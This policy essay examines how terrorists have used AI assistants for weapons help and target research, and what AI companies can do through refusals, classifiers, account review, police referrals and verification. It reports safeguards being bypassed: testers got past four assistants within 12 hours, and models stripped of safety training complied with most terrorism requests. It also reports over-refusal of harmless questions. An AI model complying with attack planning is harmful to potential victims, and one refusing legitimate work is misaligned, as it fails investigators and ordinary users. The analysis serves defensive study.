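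McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell behind the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in Delhi had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.

In the most recent of the seven cases, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning", but ICCT notes that the details are still secret.

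The table sorts the seven cases by what the person or group wanted from the AI system, and a case can appear in more than one row. "Encouragement" here includes any conversation that might strengthen someone's wish to attack, such as one about violent fantasies or the publicity an attack would get.

| What they wanted | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Las Vegas, Florida, Vienna, New York, Delhi | 5 |
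| A target or a time to attack | Florida (time only) | 1 |
| Encouragement | Florida, Vienna | 2 |
| Combining sources about a target | None known | 0 |
| Unspecified help with preparation | Pirkkala, Montreal | 2 |

None of the seven cases is known to involve aggregation, the use that would most resemble an analyst's work, though the accounts of Pirkkala and Montreal are too vague to rule it out.

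The table omits the New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, although some discussions of terrorists' use of technology include it. The attacker scouted the French Quarter in person and filmed it with smart glasses, much as David Headley filmed places in Mumbai for Lashkar-e-Taiba. He was not using the glasses to ask an AI system to combine public facts about the area.

Zero cases out of seven is a small number to reason from, and only five of the seven accounts are specific enough to be informative. Suppose those five were a random sample of all plots involving AI, and that a share p of such plots used it to combine sources about a target. The chance of finding no examples among the five would be

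(1 − p)⁵.

If such use appeared in about 45 percent of plots, the chance of finding no examples in five cases would be 5 percent. The five cases are therefore compatible with anything from no such use to use in almost half of plots. If all 30 of Tech Against Terrorism's cases were equally well described and also contained no examples, the upper limit would fall to about 10 percent.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, built a larger database of cases, covering that year's plots and attacks in which AI was used for planning. They found that plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and secrecy, to picture the planned attack, and to refine their tactics through personalized advice. Research on a target could count as learning or as refining tactics, so these categories do not show how common such research was.

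### Islamic State guidance and supporters' chat rooms

Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI around 2023, at first mainly for propaganda. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Other supporters then argued about whether their religion allowed them to use such tools.

Islamic State Khorasan, the branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, was the first to give its followers official guidance on AI. In June 2025 it published a bulletin in its magazine declaring the use of AI a religious duty for every believer. It soon retracted that declaration as a mistake, and some researchers think it did so because other jihadist groups had ridiculed it. It left the rest of the bulletin in circulation and published another on AI in the next issue.

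The bulletins warned readers about privacy and suggested uses such as translation, media work and coming up with ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke judge that the bulletins showed a shallow understanding of the technology. The bulletins did not discuss using AI to plot attacks, so they are evidence that the branch approves of AI, but not that it has used AI to choose targets.

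Supporters have been more explicit in their own chat rooms, where Broekaert and Clarke saw them discuss using chatbots for help with explosives, cyberattacks and the software for armed drones. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had obtained anything that worked, and found that people proposed serious operations more often than they demonstrated technical success. Broekaert and Clarke forecast the use of chatbots to compile open-source information about a target, but they do not describe any conversations about it.

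Some of these supporters are interested in open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. When Broekaert and Clarke searched the Islamic State's main chat server in April 2026, they found a user recommending such models because no company would see the questions and report them. Another praised the models' privacy and said they wrote flawless code.

Open models may also refuse fewer requests. Tech Against Terrorism tested two that had been stripped of their safety training. One complied with 89 percent of its terrorism-related requests and the other with all of them. Broekaert and Clarke point out that models people can run at home are often much less capable than the leading commercial ones. The difference is small for some tasks, though, such as working out where a photograph was taken, which some open models did well.

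Al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may already be using open models to modify drones. Two other researchers inferred this from recent improvements in the group's drones, according to Broekaert and Clarke, who say more evidence is needed. Even if the inference is right, this would be another use of AI for weapons, not for target research.

### Boko Haram's AI units

In Juelich's interviews, former Boko Haram members described the most organised use of AI by any armed group on record. According to HSToday, they said both main factions had set up specialist units to question AI systems, turn the answers into advice for commanders and train others. The units also managed paid subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts abroad.

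Members of the faction aligned with the Islamic State said that foreign operatives had come to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to give lessons in person. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. Members of the rival faction said that other jihadist contacts had trained them.

Former members said that AI had helped them identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and make more powerful bombs. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. HSToday's list of main uses does not mention choosing targets, but it includes "tactical planning", which could cover it.

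The accounts are also limited evidence of what AI contributed. The study did not measure how much AI had improved the factions' abilities or conclude that AI had made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass questions up to commanders or the AI units, so what some of them said about AI may be second-hand. A commander might also have had reason to say that an order came from AI, because his men admired it and would be more likely to obey. The group could also have learned from 60 deaths, rather than from AI, that it should send fewer people.

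Boko Haram assigned staff to AI units even though it already had commanders, foreign contacts and people who knew the terrain. This suggests that organised groups also have a use for AI assistants. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to let lone supporters act with fewer accomplices, but a group that consults AI through a specialist unit does not get this benefit, because the unit adds people who know what the group is planning.

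The study also shows how wrong outside observers can be. In June 2025 another article from GNET described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as emerging, "with little sophistication". But the former members said that foreign trainers had been visiting the camps since 2023. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) explains that, until the interviews, researchers had worked mostly from traces that groups left in forums and messaging channels. Such traces mainly reveal propaganda. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade before members trusted her enough to talk about AI.

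If researchers could miss training sessions for dozens of people, they could easily miss one person looking up public records at home.

### What AI companies have reported

AI companies can see conversations that researchers cannot, and several publish reports on the misuse they find. Most cases in news coverage of these reports involve computer crime or governments. Digital Watch's *Anthropic reveals hackers are ‘weaponising’ AI to launch cyberattacks* describes criminals who used Claude's coding tool against 17 organisations, including emergency services and health care providers, and North Koreans who used Claude to get jobs at large American companies under false identities. A Google report described in Digital Watch's *EU regulators, UK and eSafety lead the global push to protect children* covers experimental malware and state-linked operators in North Korea, Iran and China.

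The attack on the 17 organisations is the closest of these cases to target research by a non-state actor. The criminals automated reconnaissance, password theft and the writing of ransom demands, but they used the reconnaissance to break into computer systems and extort money. The case shows that criminals will hand an agent several stages of an operation, including researching their victims. It is unclear whether an agent could do comparable work for a physical attack, because much of what an attacker wants to know about a building or a person's movements is not on any computer the agent can reach.

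These examples do not show how often violent users try to research targets, because companies choose which cases to publish. A company may prefer to publish a new kind of hacking, which other companies can learn to defend against, rather than a conversation that could become evidence in a trial. Companies also hold relevant material that first becomes public in other ways. For example, OpenAI had flagged the chat logs of the person who carried out the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but the case became widely known because of the shooting.

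A count would be more useful than a selection of striking cases. If a company published how many accounts it had closed for apparent attack planning, and how many of those users had asked about weapons, targets or both, outsiders could compare the two kinds of request without reading any conversations. The figures would still cover only the conversations that the company's systems had detected.

### Plots that nobody hears about

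A plot involving AI becomes public only after the police identify the plotter, recover the conversation with the AI and disclose what it was about. Broekaert and Clarke note that many foiled plots never become public and that researchers rarely see the full details of successful ones. They conclude that the small number of documented cases reflects limited visibility, not an absence of plots.

How much this matters depends on how many cases get through. Let N be the number of plotters who used AI to combine facts about a target, and v the chance that any one of them becomes a public case with enough detail to recognise. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody hears of any is

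(1 − v)ᴺ.

Suppose there were ten such plotters, and that the police identified half of them, recovered the conversation for half of those, and released the details for 40 percent of the conversations they recovered. Then v, the chance that any one case becomes public, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent, and the chance of hearing about none of the ten is about 35 percent. If each step happened 80 percent of the time instead, v would be about 51 percent and the chance of hearing about none would be less than one in a thousand, so the absence of public cases would be strong evidence against there having been ten plotters. These numbers are invented, but the first set seems closer to the truth because of the secrecy around investigations.

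The steps also favour some kinds of case over others. A question about explosives is alarming on its own, so prosecutors will quote it and newspapers will print it. A request for a company's address or a summary of a planning document looks like ordinary work. The mosaic effect can therefore hide target research from investigators as well as from chatbots. This could partly explain why there are five weapons cases and no aggregation cases.

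Careful attackers are also less likely to appear in the record than careless ones. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no logs with an AI company, so investigators would probably have to seize the computer to find out. The people in the known cases include teenagers and at least one person who volunteered that he had used AI. They may not resemble a patient plotter trying to find one particular person.

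Other biases make AI's role look larger than it is. AI is new and makes a good headline, so a reporter may mention a plotter's chatbot but not the search engine he used far more. The number of plots involving chatbots would also rise as chatbots became popular, even if they gave attackers no help. Suppose that 40 people plot attacks every year and that the share of the population using chatbots grows from 10 to 50 percent. If plotters are as likely to use them as everyone else, the number of plotters who do rises from 4 to 20. This effect could explain part of the rise that Broekaert and Webber found in 2025.

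Researchers can interpret the same cases differently because the cases establish that attackers use AI but rarely show what the same people would have managed without it. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) considers terrorists' use of AI a current threat and cites research concluding that it makes groups more dangerous, but acknowledges that other scholars call this use experimental and the risk overstated. GNET finds it difficult to determine AI's specific effect even in the cases it lists.

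In the Florida shooting, Ikner named the university himself and could have learned about timing in other ways, so his use of ChatGPT is poor evidence that he needed it to choose where or when to attack. The more important question in his case may be whether a year of conversation with ChatGPT made him more willing to attack.

Complete conversations would provide better evidence than counts of cases. A researcher who read them in order might see a plotter switch targets after an answer, or give up because the assistant was no help. News reports that list weapons questions usually leave out these moments, when AI could have changed what happened. The thousands of conversations released in Florida show that courts and prosecutors can make such records available. Publishing them in full could teach other attackers, but letting vetted researchers read them in private would avoid most of that danger.

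## What AI companies can do to prevent this use

An AI company can read a plotter's conversation before anyone gets hurt, while courts and researchers usually see it afterwards, if at all. The company also decides what its assistant will answer. But users often don't say what they intend to do.

If an attacker and an honest user send the same requests, a system that reads only those requests cannot tell them apart, so it must either help both or refuse both. For example, the hypothetical reporter who worked out that a bakery chain was coming to Mill Street could have asked an assistant to find the planning notice, summarise the job advertisement and work out the location of the clock tower in the photograph. Each request is harmless alone, and even together they are consistent with local journalism. But someone who wanted to burn the shop down before it opened could ask for the same three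 things.

A company therefore needs more information, such as a stated purpose, an earlier conversation, a pattern over several weeks or proof of who the user is.

### What the rules forbid

New rules for users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's services took effect in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, forbids users to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent", such as by monitoring location, movements or online activities. It also forbids unmasking or locating people who use pseudonyms, or compiling dossiers, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". Other clauses rule out help with terrorism, violence against people or property, and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

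OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit use for terrorism or violence. They also prohibit attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization".

Neither list has a separate entry for choosing a target. Compiling a file on a person in order to attack them breaks the rules on both privacy and violence, while researching an ordinary building breaks only the rules on violence, and only if the researcher intends an attack.

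Anthropic's privacy rule on dossiers depends on the user's purpose, while OpenAI's depends on the kind of information and whether the person it describes has agreed. OpenAI's rule has no exception for journalists, so read literally, it would require a reporter to get a war criminal's authorization before using ChatGPT to assemble private details about him. OpenAI presumably doesn't enforce it that way, but a reporter cannot be sure.

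Anthropic exempts journalism, provided that nobody uses it for the prohibited purposes, but that condition is not entirely clear. For example, Bellingcat tracked ships that smuggled stolen grain. Ships are somebody's property, and the policy says users may not track people's property without consent. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also prohibits users from having agents monitor people's online activities without notice or consent. A project like BBC Eye's, whose agents collected posts from nationalist groups, would come close to breaking that rule and would have to rely on the exemption.

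Restrictions on surveillance also place some burden on police and intelligence agencies. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relays a report that the FBI, the Secret Service and other agencies, whose work includes finding attackers, felt stifled by an earlier version of Anthropic's surveillance rules. Both companies now allow exceptions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some governments, and OpenAI reviews such uses before approving them.

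OpenAI's list also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which would seem to cover a covert test like GAO's. If outsiders followed that rule, the public would know much less about how well the other rules work.

Terms of service are useful mainly because they give a company grounds for closing an account and define what its staff should look for. They are unlikely to deter someone planning a murder, and the company needs other ways to detect violations.

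### Refusing, or answering less precisely

Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT should refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It should still discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons, but leave out operational detail.

Such training can fail to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and it can also make the model refuse legitimate ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A refusal rate means little unless the over-refusal rate is reported with it, because a model that refused every request would score 100 percent on any test of harmful requests.

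The photograph test by Luo and colleagues recorded how often each model gave a checkable address and how often the address was right. The table gives results for one guess per photograph, counting a location as right if it is within 564 metres of the true location. The last column is the middle column divided by the first.

| | Gave a checkable address | Right, out of all photographs | Right, out of addresses given |
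|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 5.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 4.9% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 47% |
| People without AI | 99% | 6.0% | 6% |

The two Claude models were about as accurate as GPT-5 when they gave an address. But they gave one so rarely that they located only about 5 percent of the photographs, slightly fewer than ordinary people did with a search engine. On average, a user who relied on them would have gained nothing over working alone.

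GPT-4o gave an address even less often but still located more photographs than either Claude model, probably because it answered mainly when the picture was easy. The answer rate is therefore a poor measure of protection, and a better one is the number of correct locations a model gives.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Some of the missing answers were not refusals, since a model may be unable to answer, and the Claude models' low answer rate proved fragile. Luo and colleagues also tried five defences, with discouraging results. A ready-made safety classifier consistently labelled the photographs safe. When instructed to protect privacy, the models refused harmless questions and still answered risky ones.

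A model could also give less precise locations, naming the town where a photo or video was taken but not the street. The town is usually enough for someone curious about an old holiday photograph, but not for someone trying to find a person's home. Unfortunately, it is also not enough for a fact-checker who has to decide whether a video shows the street where a missile landed. This limit would hinder verification more than other open-source work, because verification most needs the exact place.

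A company could have its assistant give exact locations for public places and vague ones for homes. This would protect private individuals better than it would protect embassies or party offices, whose addresses are already public. The mosaic effect also weakens this protection, because someone may be able to find a person's street by combining a town, an employer and a first name.

Limits on facial recognition hinder fewer legitimate users, because few ordinary users need to identify a stranger by their face. Anthropic forbids facial recognition used to target or track someone without consent, and OpenAI forbids building face databases without consent or identifying people in public in real time. These limits mainly hinder investigators trying to identify the perpetrators of a crime. But they don't prevent identification from text, and Lermen and colleagues' agent identified two-thirds of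 its test profiles from text alone.

People who post photographs can also protect themselves. *GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the details most likely to give away a location and makes small edits to them before the owner shares the picture. Against six leading models, the edits cut the share of photographs placed within a kilometre to almost nothing and raised the typical error to more than 5,000 kilometres. The method works without any AI company's cooperation, but potential victims have to do the work themselves, and it can't help with pictures that are already online. The edits also plant false evidence, so an investigator who later tried to verify a photograph might look for the place on the wrong continent.

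### One flag in a thousand

No company has enough staff to read every conversation, so companies use classifiers, models that score text for signs of rule-breaking. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and software that matches known files. Attackers are extremely rare, which is a problem for all these systems.

Suppose that an assistant has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. A classifier flags 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else, which would be excellent performance. It flags

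0.99 × 1,000 = 990 attackers

and

0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000 innocent people.

The share of flags that are right is

990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1 percent,

or about one in a thousand.

Before any flag, the chance that a given user is an attacker is one in a million. The classifier flags attackers 990 times as often as other people, so a flag raises the chance to about one in a thousand. For a flag to be right more often than wrong, the classifier would have to flag attackers more than a million times as often as others. A request for an address is far weaker evidence than that. If attackers asked for addresses ten times as often as other users did, a single request would raise the chance only to one in 100,000.

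Catching more attackers would hardly improve the share of flags that are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a classifier that caught all 1,000 attackers would still be correct in only about one of every thousand flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise that share to about 1 percent.

A second stage of review makes a much larger difference. Suppose staff read each flagged conversation and pass on 90 percent of the attackers but only 1 percent of the innocent people, and a smaller team then investigates those cases with the same success rates.

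| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent people remaining | Share of cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Staff review | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Investigation | 802 | 100 | 89% |

At five minutes each, reading a million flagged conversations takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 50 people. A large company can afford that. The more serious problem is that strangers read the private conversations of a million people who have done nothing wrong.

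The table's figures for the reviewers are also optimistic. Many of the innocent people a classifier flags will be crime novelists, reporters covering a massacre, or people furious with a former employer, and their conversations may look alarming to a human reader too. If each later stage passes on 10 percent of the innocent people instead of 1 percent, 10,000 of them remain at the end, and only 7 percent of the final cases are correctly flagged.

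Later stages also cannot catch an attacker whom the classifier missed. A classifier could plausibly detect 99 percent of attackers who write about killing people, but not 99 percent of those who ask only for opening hours and planning documents. If it flagged 20 percent of this second group, the same three stages would find 162 of the 1,000 attackers, and 800 would never reach the later stages.

### Reviewing an account over time

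AI companies can assess a user's messages together, since a month of messages may reveal a risk that a single message does not. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks appear only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several, and its reviewers consider a user's behaviour over time. Reviewing requests together is a natural way to address the mosaic effect, because the company combines a user's requests much as the user combines the facts.

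Looking for several signs together can work because each independent sign multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker. Suppose that three signs are each 20 times as common among attackers as among other users, and that they occur independently. The combination is 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, times as common among attackers, which raises the chance that a user who shows all three is an attacker from one in a million to about one in 125. A fourth such sign raises it to about one in seven. In practice the signs overlap, since a person who is fascinated by old massacres may also ask about guns, so four signs may provide little more evidence than two.

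In October OpenAI announced changes that rely on this kind of context. ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

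Another change will make ChatGPT give less detail about past mass attacks regardless of the user's age, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Bot Mutiny adds that the user's reason for asking won't matter either, so a historian will get the same limited answer as an admirer of the killer. OpenAI probably chose this because people can lie about their reasons. But the first change looks more promising for target research. It could make ChatGPT cautious when a user who has just written about hurting people asks for an address, without affecting other users.

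Account review misses anything the company cannot see, including what a user does on other services. It also misses a patient attacker who never mentions violence. Review can also harm people in distress. Someone who wants to talk through a violent fantasy they don't intend to act on may say less if a stranger could read the conversation, and may then get no help at all.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

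In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the rules. They also considered whether to tell the police, but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral at the time. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, as the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports. Once the shooter's name was public, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

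The classifier therefore worked, and so did the first human review. What failed was the decision about what to do next, and then the ban. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for referrals, so that a user need not have mentioned a target, a means and a time, and promised four further steps:

- continued work on those criteria with the Canadian government and experts
- a direct contact with the Canadian police
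- better efforts to calm users and direct them to help near where they live
- stronger detection of banned users who return

The letter says that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today.

That is only partly reassuring, because everyone now knows whose account it was. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violence, and ten of them belong to future killers. If staff can't tell the ten from the rest, reporting every account would produce 999 needless reports for each useful one, while reporting none would miss all ten killers. The right threshold depends on how much the ten stand out. The public doesn't know that, or how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence.

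A report might not have prevented the shooting either. The police would have had to find the person, take the matter seriously and have legal grounds to act, perhaps months before there was a plan. But they would have had a chance to intervene, and could have combined the chats with whatever else they knew. The ban took one tool away from the shooter but gave the police no such chance, and OpenAI lost sight of the shooter until the second account came to light.

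British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September and says the company refused to give it the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's attorney general has also asked Ottawa to change the criminal law so that someone is accountable for what AI does (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). After a journalist revealed some of the conversations, the federal government said they raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

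### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person or how many led to charges. Nobody outside the company can work out what share of the referrals were right.

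OpenAI volunteered more cases in three months than the number of government requests it received for the content of users' data in six months. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests.

A company's report to law enforcement can lead to the detention of the person it names. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, and the FBI passed the information to the Brazilian government. The Brazilian authorities say that for two months he talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. They held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and says OpenAI supplied only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

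The report may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man spent almost two months in custody because of a chat. The missing replies matter either way because a sentence that looks like a plan on its own may be an answer to a question or a line in a story.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful would be the number of referrals that the police judged worth pursuing, which would give a rough estimate of precision, and the number of known attackers who had used ChatGPT without OpenAI reporting them, which would show some of the misses. The police would have to supply much of this information, and they may be reluctant to discuss open cases.

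### Verified access for professionals

If an attacker and an investigator ask the same question, a company can try to establish who is asking. Anthropic already does this for computer-security researchers and life scientists, who can apply for access with adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Its policy lists no equivalent for open-source investigators. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners case by case, and it gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example, so a police force has a clearer route to an exception than a human rights group that investigates the police.

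Extending verification to investigators would improve detection only slightly. Suppose 300,000 of the million innocent people the classifier flagged were reporters, researchers and others who could prove their profession. Exempting them would leave 990 attackers among about 700,000 innocent people, so about one flag in 700 would be correct, instead of one in a thousand.

Verifying users is mainly useful because it lets a company be stricter with everyone else. An assistant could give vague locations by default and exact ones to a verified fact-checker. Planet kept a similar exception during the Iran war for images in the public interest.

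The burden of these checks would fall on people without an institution behind them, including the many volunteers, freelancers and exiles who do open-source work without a press card. In some countries, it is dangerous to be named on a list of human rights investigators, and if a company keeps such a list, others could use it to choose targets. Established organisations could vouch for small ones, and the company could keep only a record that the check took place.

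Verification also fails when the attacker is a professional or is using a professional's account. Companies would therefore still need to do some account review for verified users, with a higher threshold for reading their work.

### Whether open-weight models make this pointless

These measures apply only to assistants that a company runs itself. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, and Tech Against Terrorism found that versions stripped of their safety training refuse little or nothing. One objection to the measures is therefore that they burden millions of honest users when an attacker can switch to an open-weight model.

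How much that matters depends on how many attackers switch and how good the alternative is. Suppose that a company's assistant would give attackers an uplift of 20 percentage points and an open-weight model would give them 12. If the company's assistant refused every attacker and 30 percent of them switched, the average uplift would be

0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points

instead of 20. If they all switched, it would be 12. The safeguards would achieve nothing only if everyone switched and the open model was just as good.

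These numbers are invented, and refusals are less reliable than in the example. But the known cases suggest that many attackers do not switch to open-weight models. The shooter in Florida, the suspect in Vienna and the cell in Delhi all used ChatGPT, although open-weight models were available. People who plan attacks often use whatever is already on their phones. Some Islamic State supporters recommend open models for privacy, though, so the share of attackers who switch may grow.

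Even a temporary obstacle buys time, as defenders of safeguards usually argue, but much of that time has already passed for target research. The models that identified pseudonymous Hacker News users were leading models about a year ago, and open models a few months behind should be able to do something similar by now. Open models were also not far behind in the *GeoContext* test, where they located about a third of the photographs and the best closed model located about half. A delay is more useful for abilities that even the best systems lack, such as turning a vague aim into the right questions without an expert's help. Governments could use the delay to remove officials' home addresses from public records.

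A better argument for safeguards is that they slow people down, though this deters only some people. GAO's testers got past the safeguards of four assistants in less than 12 hours, so a persistent attacker would be delayed by about a day, but an impulsive teenager may give up sooner. Running a good model at home also takes equipment and some skill, although people can also use open models through websites.

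Detection is the strongest reason for companies to keep trying to prevent this use. An attacker who uses a company's assistant may leave a record that leads to a report or helps investigators afterwards, as the Vienna logs did. Refusals and bans conflict with detection because they give attackers a reason to move to tools that nobody monitors. OpenAI's decision to close the Tumbler Ridge account without telling the police had this drawback. It makes sense for a company to decide whether to report a case before closing the account, because it may not see any of the user's later activity.

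The objection that attackers can switch to another model holds for patient attackers with technical skills, who are also the most likely to benefit from careful target research. It doesn't hold for the careless majority in the known cases. The possibility of switching should also affect which safeguards a company chooses. If an assistant refuses to name a street for anyone, it inconveniences every fact-checker and stops only the attackers who won't download another model. Far fewer people are inconvenienced if the assistant becomes cautious after a user has written about killing people, and this can still catch attackers who never thought of switching.
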